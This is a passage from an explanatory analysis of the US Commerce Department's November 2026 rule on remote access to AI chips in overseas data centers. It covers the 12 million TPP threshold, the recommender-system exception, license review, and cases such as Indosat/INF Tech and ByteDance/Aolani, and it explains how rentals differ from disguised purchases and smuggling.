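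BIS allowed some shipments already in transit on 19 November to be delivered under the old terms. Morrison Foerster describes this as a conditional 30-day clause, and AIAIAI.FYI gives the last day as 21 December 2026.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 H100s are below the threshold of 12,000,000 and 758 are above it. It takes fewer newer chips to exceed the threshold. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 and H200, has a dense speed of about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 36,000. In Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 racks, which hold 72 of these chips, each chip runs somewhat faster and has a TPP of about 40,000.

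| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips an operator can provide without crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 333 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 |

Operators usually rent out whole servers, so the practical limits are a little lower. The limit for H100s is 94 servers, which contain 752 chips and total 11.9 million TPP. A 95th server would bring the total to just over 12 million. The limit for GB200s is four racks.

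The Hangzhou company's 1,024 chips have a combined TPP of 16.2 million, so its original plan now requires a license. But it could rent 94 servers instead of 128 without a license and train the same model in about 123 days instead of 90. This is possible because TPP measures how fast chips calculate, and BIS set no limit on how long a customer may use them. With 94 servers, a tenant could use the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in a little over five months.

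The threshold is a much greater obstacle to the largest training runs. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on trained models began at 10²⁶ computing operations. 752 H100s would need more than four years to perform that many, even at their full 16-bit speed, which no real training run reaches. A developer that wants to keep up with the leading American companies can't wait that long. The threshold therefore allows developers to train models like those that Chinese developers trained in 2024, but makes it impractical to train the largest models without a license.

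Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule, published less than two years earlier, had an exception for small purchases of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient. That is about 1,700 H100s, and BIS regarded such amounts as no significant risk to national security. It now calls less than half as much "significant". However, the exception was for ordinary buyers, while the new threshold concerns companies that BIS wants to keep away from advanced chips altogether.

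Some deals below 12 million TPP may still need a license. The older headquarters test has no minimum size, so if BIS is right that it covers chips bought "for" a Chinese company that never owns them, a supplier would need a license even for a small cluster built to order for one Chinese customer. The new threshold is an argument against that reading, because BIS would hardly have needed to define a significant amount of computing power if the law already required a license for any amount.

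### Several tenants and several sites

The arithmetic is simple when one Chinese company rents one cluster in one building. If five unrelated Chinese start-ups instead each rent 200 H100s from the same operator in Johor, each has 3.2 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million.

BIS's own descriptions support both readings. Its summary of the rule refers to data centers that supply computing power to "companies" headquartered in the restricted places, while the background section refers to a significant volume provided to "an entity". Wiley Rein also used the singular in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, while Morrison Foerster used the plural and described the threshold as a limit on access at a data center.

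Adding the tenants together is the safer reading, and probably what BIS intended. The threshold is in "aggregate" TPP, and if each tenant had its own allowance, one site could rent 750 H100s to each of a hundred Chinese companies without a license. The drawback is that an operator just below the threshold could need a license because a start-up wants 20 more chips, and the start-up has no way to know how much other Chinese customers are renting.

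When a tenant rents chips at several sites, their computing power is counted together if the sites are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as networked sites that pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, in effect operating as one. Suppose the Hangzhou company rents 512 H100s in Johor and 512 on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, all from one operator. Each site provides 8.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold if the operator keeps the sites separate. If the operator runs them as a single pool, the total is 16.2 million TPP and the arrangement needs a license.

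The Hangzhou company could also rent from two operators that know nothing of each other and connect the sites with its own software. The chips would then work as a unified whole, but neither operator would have linked them. Even if the definition covers this arrangement, a supplier that knows of only one site does not know that the total exceeds 12 million. The chips in Johor and Batam would have to exchange partial results over a much slower connection than the one inside a building, which would slow their work. That matters little for answering users' questions, because each server can do so on its own.

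Large cloud companies may struggle to decide which chips to count, because their customers often share a pool and use more or fewer from hour to hour. A Chinese customer might reserve 100 H100s, use 600 on a busy afternoon and have permission to use 2,000. An operator could count any of these figures as the computing power it provides, and only the last is above the threshold. Counting the chips a customer can use at any one time would fit the rule's purpose best, because a customer could otherwise reserve few chips and use many. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the way computing power is added up as key subjects for industry comments.

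### The exception for recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers use to decide which products to show a visitor and social media companies use to choose the next video. A popular app makes these choices many times a day for each user, which can take thousands of AI chips. BIS made the exception because, it says, these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as the computing it wants to restrict.

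The exception also seems to cover services that were running before the rule. BIS introduced the exception in the preamble right after describing the 90-day deadline, and wrote that "the license requirement" would not apply. If so, a Chinese video company could keep running its recommendation system in Malaysia after 17 February without a license, however many chips it used.

But the exception depends on what the chips are used for, which can change. A company could use 2,000 H100s to recommend videos during the day and to train a language model at night. An operator that rents out bare servers might notice a change in the pattern of power use but could not see which program was running. The technical difference between recommender systems and language models is also narrowing, as developers of recommender systems have begun to use similar large neural networks. It is debatable whether a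 network that both recommends products and answers customers' questions about them is still a recommender system.

Mixed use also makes it unclear which chips count. Suppose a Chinese company uses 2,000 H100s in one data center for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If the operator may leave out the recommendation chips, the remaining 500 come to 7.9 million TPP and need no license. If the exception applies only when a customer does nothing but recommendations, all 2,500 chips count and the total is 39.6 million. Leaving out the recommendation chips fits BIS's reasoning better, because BIS regards recommendation work as harmless whatever else a company does. But this reading also gives the customer a strong reason to label as much of its work as possible as recommendation.

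### How BIS will review applications

BIS can approve applications for a license under section 744.24, and it has committed to reviewing them case by case, without presuming approval or denial. It can therefore treat a Chinese carmaker's research differently from a cluster for a company with military customers, and it can attach conditions to a license.

This treats some rentals more leniently than sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on sales to China, limits case-by-case review to chips no more powerful than the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, as Pillsbury explains. The B200 does not qualify, so BIS would still apply a presumption of denial to an application to sell B200s to the Hangzhou company in China. But it would review case by case an application to supply the same chips to a Tokyo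 operator that rents them to that company.

There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, because rented chips stay outside China, where the operator can cut off access if the customer breaks the conditions. But case-by-case review gives an operator little help in planning, because BIS can still refuse nearly every application.

### Shipments to the five countries

The other, much simpler license requirement has applied since 19 November. A supplier needs a license to send any advanced AI chip to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with one large exclusion. The requirement applies to any quantity, even if the buyer has no connection with China. For example, a Malaysian bank cannot receive a single H100 server for its own fraud detection unless the supplier has a license.

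BIS chose these countries for their risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored the older requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed. An operator that moves chips from Malaysia to Vietnam therefore also needs a license.

The exclusion is for chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. An American cloud company can still bring chips into its data center in Johor without a license for the destination, as long as BIS receives the required reports. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are due monthly and that the American companies must file them. Morrison Foerster, however, places the duty on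 the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, which may be a server maker rather than the company that receives the chips.

The exclusion could cover a large part of the construction in Johor, given how many of the builders' clients are American cloud companies. It doesn't free them from section 744.24, however. The following cases, each with the same 128 H100 servers, show how the two requirements combine:

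| Who receives the servers, and for whom | License because of the destination? | License because of the data center's use? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor, for Malaysian banks | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator in Johor, for the Hangzhou company | Yes | Yes |
| American cloud company in Johor, for Malaysian banks | No, with reports | No |
| American cloud company in Johor, for the Hangzhou company | No, with reports | Yes |
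| Japanese operator in Tokyo, for the Hangzhou company | No | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Tokyo, for a Chinese shop's recommendation system | No | No |

The 12 million TPP threshold therefore matters less in Southeast Asia than elsewhere when a local operator buys new chips. A Malaysian operator that plans to rent only 500 H100s to Chinese customers still needs a license to import them, and BIS can ask about the customers when it reviews the application. The threshold still matters for chips already in the region, for American cloud companies there, and for operators in countries such as Japan.

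Morrison Foerster notes that the new requirement applies to transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian operator now needs a license to sell a used H100 server to another Malaysian company. BIS treats a new Chinese tenant as a change in the use of a chip, and a change of use within one country is an in-country transfer. If every new tenant counted as a change of use, a Malaysian operator would need a license for each new customer, even a Malaysian one renting a single server. BIS is unlikely to want to review every cloud contract. It could avoid this by treating "renting out computing power" as one continuing use, with an exception for large-scale service to Chinese companies.

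### Objections and early effects

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but said in its press release that the National Security Council, which advises the president, and the Treasury Department had written the text and directed the work. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the work as the Commerce Department's, relying on two people familiar with the process.

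A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual authorship does not invalidate the rule, because BIS adopted it under its own powers. But BIS staff will have to answer operators' questions about wording that the agency says other people chose.

CyberScoop noted that BIS used its authority under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to put the 132-page rule into force without first asking for public comments. The rule is "interim final", which means that it binds companies at once but the agency may revise it later. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, about a month before operators with existing Chinese customers must have their licenses. Prior notice would have given suppliers time to rush chips to the region before the requirements took effect, which is a good argument for acting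 quickly, but it does not explain why the method of counting tenants and sites had to remain so uncertain.

*No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), pointed to a gap in the United States itself, where a Chinese company can still legally build a data center and use it from abroad. A server that goes from a factory in California to a data center in Virginia is never exported, so the Hangzhou company could rent its 1,024 H100s there without anyone needing a license under section 744.24.

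BIS could reply that the Export Control Reform Act gives it power over exports rather than domestic sales, and that American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia. The limit on BIS's power is a reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote access directly. Easier inspection partly addresses smuggling, but it doesn't address the worry that a Chinese company will train a powerful model, since the company can transfer the model file out of Virginia as easily as out of Johor.

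Competitors could object that the exclusion for American companies is unfair. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers has to wait for a license, while an American rival in Malaysia can take delivery as long as it meets the reporting requirements. BIS can defend the difference by arguing that American courts and investigators can easily reach a parent company in the United States. That makes violations easier to punish, but it doesn't mean the chips are monitored more closely.

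China objected to the whole rule. Its Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Suppliers and banks acted before the February deadline. Nanos and colleagues cited a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also wrote that Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These are early reports from an industry with much at stake, and a delayed contract may still go ahead once a license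 arrives.

Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Selling will also be difficult, because a Malaysian operator now needs a license to sell to another Malaysian company. It can sell to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a license if the required reports have been properly filed and the buyer does not plan to rent the chips to large Chinese customers.

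## How rental, disguised purchase and smuggling differ

A Chinese company can get the use of restricted chips in three ways that the press often runs together:

- In a **true rental**, an independent operator buys the chips for its own business, runs them and sells time on them.
- In a **disguised purchase**, an intermediary holds title, meaning legal ownership, but the tenant in substance controls the machines and carries most of the costs and risks of owning them.
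- In **physical diversion**, someone sends the chips to China without a license. This is what people usually mean by smuggling.

Two technology sites summarized the same Wall Street Journal investigation but placed the chips in different countries. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reported that they had "made their way to China". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* placed them with an operator in Jakarta, Indonesia. Sending them to China would have required an American license under every version of the rules since 2022, while renting them out in Jakarta was completely legal, according to lawyers cited by Tom's Hardware.

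### The facts that separate them

| Fact | True rental | Disguised purchase | Physical diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The operator | An intermediary, on paper | Often a front company, then the buyer in China |
| Location of the chips | Outside China | Outside China | China |
| Administrative control | The tenant runs its programs, but the operator can remove it | The tenant, with an owner that has little real power over the machines | The user in China |
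| Who chose and paid for the hardware | The operator, with its own or borrowed money | The tenant, often before the intermediary bought anything | The buyer in China, through middlemen |
| Exclusivity | The operator can rent to others | Only the tenant may use the machines | Only the buyer uses them |
| Length of contract | Hours to a few years | Most of the chips' useful life | None, or a false rental contract |
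| Who keeps the machines at the end | The operator | The tenant, or whoever it chooses | The buyer |

The chips' location distinguishes smuggling from rental and disguised purchase, and an official can in principle check it by visiting the building. The remaining facts are in contracts, bank records and lists of who holds which passwords.

A Chinese engineer's full administrative control of a server in Johor is weak evidence of a disguised purchase, because every tenant of bare servers controls them down to the operating system. The likely response to a missed payment is better evidence. An operator that had borrowed $40 million to buy the servers would lock the tenant out and look for another customer. An intermediary that had bought them with the tenant's money would have no loan to repay and little reason to do anything.

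An arrangement can also change from one kind to another. Suppose an operator rents its H100s to the Hangzhou company for two years and then sells them to a dealer who ships them to Shenzhen. The rental may have been lawful throughout, but the shipment is an unlicensed re-export. Mustaffa reported that US and Singapore authorities are investigating Megaspeed over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

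### The long, exclusive, prepaid lease

The hardest arrangement to classify has features of both a rental and a purchase. Suppose the Hangzhou company signs a four-year contract for 128 servers before the Johor operator has ordered them. The company specifies the model and the network, no other customer may use the machines, and the company pays each year in advance. But the operator holds title, employs the technicians and keeps the servers when the contract ends.

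None of these terms is suspicious on its own. AI chips lose value quickly, and banks are reluctant to finance a cluster without a committed customer. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, told investors before its 2025 stock market listing that its customers typically sign for two to five years and pay part of the price up front. A Chinese tenant with the same terms may simply be a large customer.

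Accountants draw a similar line, because companies used to keep large obligations off their balance sheets by calling them rentals. Under IFRS 16, the international standard on leases, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period. Control means that the customer gets substantially all the economic benefit of using the asset and can direct its use. An asset does not count as identified if the supplier can readily swap it for another throughout the period and would gain by doing so.

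In the standard's server examples, a customer has a lease if it uses a particular server for three years and decides what to run on it. A customer that buys a network service does not have a lease, even if the supplier places servers in the customer's building, because the supplier decides how to run them and when to replace them.

On this test, even the original 90-day rental in Johor might contain a lease, because the tenant directed the use of 128 specific servers, though the standard lets companies leave leases of a year or less off the balance sheet. A managed cloud customer whose jobs run on whatever machines are free is buying a service, which was roughly the situation in the 2009 advisory opinion.

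But a lease is still a long way from a purchase. US accounting rules have a further test for that, which separates an operating lease, an ordinary rental, from a finance lease, which resembles buying on credit. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions:

1. Ownership passes to the customer by the end.
2. The customer has an option to buy and is reasonably certain to use it.
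3. The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life. Companies commonly use 75 percent.
4. The present value of the payments is substantially all of the asset's fair value. Companies commonly use 90 percent.
5. The asset is so specialized that the owner would have no other use for it afterwards.

Suppose the 128 servers cost $40 million and have a useful life of five years. The four-year contract covers 80 percent of that life. If the tenant pays $10.5 million for the hardware at the start of each year, the payments are worth about $37.6 million today at 8 percent interest, or 94 percent of the price. The contract is a finance lease by both measures. The 90-day rental covers 5 percent of the servers' life and, at $2.50 per chip-hour, would cost about $5.5 million, or 14 percent of the price.

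Under American commercial law, too, a contract's label does not determine how it is treated. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a "lease" that the customer cannot cancel counts as a sale on credit, regardless of who holds title on paper, if it runs for the goods' whole remaining economic life or if the customer can keep them at the end for a nominal sum.

These tests would be imperfect for chips. If an AI server has a useful life of four years, an ordinary three-year contract covers 75 percent of that life, so many rentals between American companies would count as purchases. Accounting rules are also meant to determine whose books should show the asset and the debt. However its accountants classify the contract, the Hangzhou company has not taken delivery of any hardware, whereas an airline with a finance lease on a plane has taken delivery of the plane.

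I think the best way to tell a rental from a disguised purchase is to look at how much risk the operator keeps. In a true rental, the operator loses money if the tenant goes bankrupt after a year or a new chip halves the rental price, whereas in a disguised purchase the tenant has already covered that loss. The four-year contract leaves the operator with some risk, because the operator has collected only one year's payment in advance and owns the servers in the fifth year, whatever they are then worth. That contract is closer to a purchase than the 90-day rental is, but it is not one.

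### What the law makes decisive

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain no test for a disguised purchase. Besides the end user, who receives and ultimately uses the item, they name three other parties to a transaction, in definitions that BIS publishes:

- The **purchaser** is the party abroad that enters into the transaction to buy the item.
- An **intermediate consignee** takes possession as someone's agent, in order to get the item to its final recipient.
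- The **ultimate consignee** is the main party abroad that receives the item.

The definitions of the ultimate consignee and the end user depend on who receives and uses the goods, not on who holds title. Ownership matters mainly because a server's owner normally takes delivery of it. Nobody would call a bank the end user of the chips because it financed the purchase and holds title until the loan is repaid.

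The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore challenge a disguised purchase under the old law in two ways. It could show that the tenant had received the machines, for example because the tenant's staff accepted the delivery, held the keys to the racks and decided who could enter. Or it could rely on its claim that the older headquarters test covers chips bought "for" a Chinese company. Who chose the hardware, who paid and how long the contract ran would all be evidence for either argument, but none of these facts alone would settle it.

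The intermediary would be difficult to treat as just an intermediate consignee, because it keeps the servers instead of delivering them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a somewhat better argument from its January 2026 rule, which refers to "remote end users" and so suggests that a person can be an end user without receiving the chip. But BIS wrote that phrase for license applications, and it doesn't change the general definition of "end user".

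Before 19 November 2026, the decisive facts were where the chips went, where the recipient and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, and what the supplier knew. Under section 744.24, the new data center requirement, it also matters how much computing power the data center provides, where the companies that receive that power are headquartered, and whether they use it for an exempt recommendation system.

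Title, exclusivity and prepayment do not matter under section 744.24. A data center that provides 1,024 H100s to the Hangzhou company is above the threshold whether the company rents them for a week or has effectively bought them. The rule is easier to apply than the old law because BIS no longer has to prove that a rental contract was a sham.

The distinction still matters below the threshold, where the older headquarters test might cover a disguised purchase but not a true rental. It also matters for penalties on past deals, and BIS could consider it when reviewing applications for new deals.

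Physical diversion is a simpler case because shipping even one H100 to China requires a license. Calling the arrangement a rental in the contract does not change that.

### INF Tech and Indosat

PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware gave different countries for the chips that served INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer. At 72 chips per rack, that is 2,304 chips.

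Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* reports that Indosat bought the racks in mid-2024, only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as a customer. It also says that representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder Qi Yuan is a professor, were present around the negotiations. PC Gamer also reports that the customer was found before the purchase, but this is weak confirmation because both sites drew on the Wall Street Journal.

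The location rules out diversion to China. Title and operation point to a true rental, since an Indonesian company bought the racks and Tom's Hardware reported that the operator was in Jakarta. Indosat is also unlikely to be a front, because it is one of Indonesia's largest mobile phone companies.

The order of events does suggest a disguised purchase, but only weakly. The racks may have been bought specifically for INF Tech, but a telecom company has good commercial reasons to find a customer before spending $100 million on servers. The case for a disguised purchase would be much stronger if INF Tech had paid for the hardware, or if it could take the racks or direct their sale when the contract ended.

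Under the law before November 2026, this was most likely a lawful rental. BIS did not enforce a license requirement for Indonesia, and the recipient was Indosat. BIS could still argue that Aivres needed a license because the racks were "for" INF Tech.

The delivery date affects that argument because a license requirement applies when the chips move, not when the parties sign. Nvidia's partners did not deliver GB200 racks in large numbers until 2025, so the delivery probably came after BIS adopted its broader "on behalf of" wording in January of that year. That wording fits a purchase with a customer already in place better than "destined to" does.

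The legal position has been clearer since 19 November. At a total processing performance (TPP) of 40,000 per chip, the racks total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. If Indosat was already providing all 32 racks to INF Tech when the rule appeared, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a license. Otherwise it would have to cut the service to four racks or end it. The exception for recommendation systems does not cover models for finance and health. Aivres would need a license to send the same racks today, because of both the destination and the data center's use.

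Aivres also attracted attention for its ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, PC Gamer reported. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes Aivres as Inspur's renamed American subsidiary and mentions federal investigations.

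Indosat's service would not be smuggling even if investigators found that Aivres broke the law. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States and was not an export. When the racks are shipped on to Jakarta, the headquarters test applies to the company the chips are for, not to the seller's shareholders. Inspur's stake in Aivres is a reason to examine Aivres's sales closely, including whether the chips stayed where they were supposed to go.

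### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned a much larger arrangement. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 12 March 2026 that it was working with the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud to deploy about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems, containing roughly 36,000 chips, in Malaysia. ByteDance intended to use them for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

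Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and Aivres would again supply the servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia had no objection to the deal and considered ByteDance's use of such a cluster legal as long as the builders had complied with American export controls. Nvidia's position doesn't settle the legal dispute, which is about whether delivering the chips needed a license.

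The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* described the plan in its headline as circumventing the US export ban. ByteDance could not have bought these chips for use in China, but that alone does not make renting them in Malaysia unlawful.

This is a true rental, judged by who owns the chips, where they are and who operates them. The funding is harder to explain. An Aolani spokesperson told the Journal that the company had about $100 million of hardware, and the new cluster would cost around $2.5 billion, or 25 times as much. Tom's Hardware wrote that it was not completely clear who was funding the cluster.

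A small operator can finance a large cluster in several ways. If Aolani borrowed from banks on the strength of a long contract with ByteDance, it would owe the debt and could lose everything if ByteDance left. That would be ordinary project finance, like a power station borrowing against an agreement to sell its electricity. If ByteDance instead paid for the racks in advance and had exclusive use of them for most of their useful life, Aolani would bear little risk, and the arrangement would look much more like a disguised purchase.

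Before 19 November 2026, BIS would have had a difficult case if a bank had financed the cluster. Aolani would then have been an independent recipient in a country for which BIS enforced no license requirement, provided that its ultimate parent was not headquartered in China or another restricted place. If ByteDance had instead ordered and paid for the whole cluster, BIS would have had a serious argument that the chips were for ByteDance, although Aolani could have cited the advisory opinions on cloud computing in response.

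The new rule makes the source of the money much less important. The 36,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 1.44 billion, 120 times the threshold. At full 16-bit speed, they would take about 13 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, compared with more than four years for the largest H100 cluster below the threshold.

The date on which the service began decides what Aolani has to do:

| Position on 19 November 2026 | What the rule requires |
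|---|---|
| Aolani was already providing more than the threshold to ByteDance | A license by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| The racks were installed but Aolani was not yet serving Chinese companies | A license before it provides more than the threshold |
| The racks had not been shipped | A license for the delivery, because of both the destination and the planned use |

ByteDance also runs the recommendation system that chooses videos for TikTok users. If it used 20,000 of the chips for that system and BIS allowed Aolani to leave them out of the count, the other 16,000 would still have a TPP of 640 million, or 53 times the threshold. The purposes Reuters reported were research and AI services for customers, not recommendation.

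ByteDance was also reportedly considering more than 7,000 B200 chips at a data center in Indonesia. Those chips would have a combined TPP of at least 252 million, about 21 times the threshold, so that site would need a license even if it had no link to the one in Malaysia.

### Training data carried on hard drives

A tenant's engineers can also bring their data to the chips in person. The legal result is much the same as for an upload, although it looks more like smuggling. The Hangzhou company's 60 terabytes of text would fit on three 20-terabyte drives. A company that trains on video has a practical reason to fly its data in, because five petabytes would take 46 days to send over a 10-gigabit line but would fit on 250 such drives, which a few people can carry in their luggage.

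Before November 2026, carrying the data by hand on drives would not have made a lawful rental an export of chips, because the servers stay in Johor with the operator. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not normally cover a Chinese company's own text or video, so the drives would matter only if they held something the EAR control, such as restricted American software or technical data.

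Since 19 November, the same journey does not avoid a license either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's new requirement covers access to computing power, whether the data arrive by cable or by plane. If the engineers use 300 H100s, the combined TPP is 4.7 million and the data center is below the threshold, assuming it has no other large Chinese customers.

The engineers could then take the trained model home on a drive. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the control on model weights, which had never been enforced.

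The proposed Remote Access Security Act could treat the visit differently from an ordinary rental. Engineers working at a terminal beside the servers might not meet its definition of remote access, but they would if they logged in after returning to Hangzhou.

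## Who the customer really is, and what the operator must know

Whether a rental needs a license under section 744.24, the November rule's data center requirement, depends on where the companies that get the computing power are headquartered. But an operator in Johor starts with only a name on a contract, an address and a bank account, and the name may belong to a company formed a month ago.

### Five tests of identity

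Suppose a company called Tamarind wants to rent 1,024 H100s in Johor. It is registered in Singapore, but its chief executive and senior managers work in Kuala Lumpur. A holding company registered in the Cayman Islands and run entirely from Hangzhou owns 55 percent of the shares. A Chinese company on the Entity List owns another 30 percent, and Tamarind's staff own the rest. Tamarind will use the chips to train a model that a hospital group in Seoul has ordered.

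| Test | Question | Answer for Tamarind |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Where did the founders register the company? | Singapore |
| Headquarters | Where do the people who run it work? | Malaysia |
| Ultimate parent | Which company at the top of the chain controls it, and where is that company's headquarters? | The holding company, in China |
| Ownership share | How much of it do listed parties own? | 30 percent |
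| Beneficial use | Whose work will the chips do? | A South Korean hospital group's |

Tamarind's ultimate parent is enough to bring the rental under section 744.24, even though Tamarind's managers work in Kuala Lumpur. The Korean hospital group's involvement does not change this, because the operator still supplies the computing power to Tamarind.

Place of incorporation is the easiest fact to check, since most countries keep a company register, but it is also the least useful. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent are both registered in the Cayman Islands.

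Headquarters is a better test but a vaguer one, because BIS did not define "headquarters" or "ultimate parent" in its May 2026 guidance on the subject. American courts have a definition that they use to help decide whether a federal court can hear a case. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. By that standard, Tamarind's headquarters would be in Kuala Lumpur even if most of its engineers worked elsewhere.

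The ultimate parent is usually the company with a majority of the votes, but a company can also control a business in other ways. Under international accounting rules, a shareholder with 40 percent can be a parent if the other shares are so scattered that nobody can outvote it. Many Chinese internet companies control parts of their business through contracts instead of shares, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in their industry. An operator that checks only the share register can miss a parent that has control through contracts.

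### Companies that are hard to place

Chinese founders often set up companies in Singapore, and some move existing ones there. The AI start-up Manus, for example, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The founders' citizenship is not part of the headquarters test. If they live in Singapore and run the company from there, it is a Singapore company under the test, even if most of its engineers are in Hangzhou. If the Singapore office is only a mailing address with two clerks and the founders make every decision in Hangzhou, the headquarters is in Hangzhou.

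The case is harder when a founder who lives in Hangzhou personally owns all the shares. The company has no parent company, so whether it needs a license depends only on where it is headquartered. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centers and chip exporters to look into "direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in" China. An operator therefore has to find out about the founder's shares, even though those shares alone don't make a license necessary.

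If the engineers in Hangzhou work for a local subsidiary with its own management, that subsidiary is arguably headquartered in China, even though its parent is in Singapore. Computing power that the operator supplies to the subsidiary would then count toward the threshold. Computing power supplied to a German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai would also count on the same reading.

A joint venture may have no ultimate parent. Suppose the Hangzhou company and a Malaysian telecom company each own half of a venture in Kuala Lumpur and appoint the same number of directors. Neither can decide anything alone, and under accounting rules neither is the parent. If the Hangzhou company buys another 2 percent and gains a majority on the board, the venture then has a Chinese parent, though its staff and work stay the same. Even if the Hangzhou company stays at 50 percent, the operator would need to know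 who receives the trained model, because section 744.24 also covers computing power supplied *for* a Chinese company.

### What "to or for" covers

Access is most clearly provided "to" a Chinese company when that company signs the contract and gets the passwords. If a Singapore reseller with no Chinese owners rents 1,024 H100s and sublets them, only the chips its Chinese customers can use count toward the threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP). The total is 11.1 million for 700 chips and 12.7 million for 800. The reseller could therefore cross the threshold by signing one new customer, and the operator would not know unless the reseller told it.

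The operator can write a limit on Chinese customers into the reseller's contract and ask for a monthly count of them. The reseller has a good commercial reason to refuse to name its customers, because the operator could use the names to offer them a lower price directly. Without names, though, the operator can't check the count.

The word "for" covers customers who never log in to the machines. Suppose a Tokyo company trains a model that the Hangzhou company has ordered, then sends it the finished file. The Hangzhou company has no password and no contract with the operator, but it gets everything it would have got by renting the chips itself. Without the word "for", any Chinese developer could avoid the rule by hiring a foreign contractor. BIS used a similar phrase, "for or on behalf of", in May 2025. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets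 that phrase as "directly or indirectly".

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a Johor data center of the Malaysian group YTL. If the report is right, Speedmatrix ran the machines and Alibaba was the beneficial user, the party whose work the chips did.

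The word must have limits, though. If the Tokyo company trains a general translation model and sells copies to 50 customers, one of them in Hangzhou, it would be odd to say the company trained the model for the Hangzhou customer. A reasonable test is whether the job would have run without the Chinese company. An order, a specification and payment in advance all suggest that it would not have. The answer could be yes or no for a development project that a Chinese partner partly funds and whose results everyone shares.

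### The 50 percent affiliates rule

None of this depends on a fixed ownership percentage. BIS adopted one in September 2025 for a different purpose, to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Its "Affiliates Rule" extends the list's restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies (BIS, 2025). The rule also covers companies owned by parties on some other American lists.

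The *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* from the data company Kharon explains how to add up ownership shares. If one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent, the firm is restricted because their combined share is 50 percent. If that firm owns half of a second firm, the second is restricted too, because the calculation starts again at each level, even though the two listed companies have a combined economic interest of only 25 percent in it. But the rule does not cover a firm that is 49 percent owned by a listed company, or that firm's wholly owned subsidiaries.

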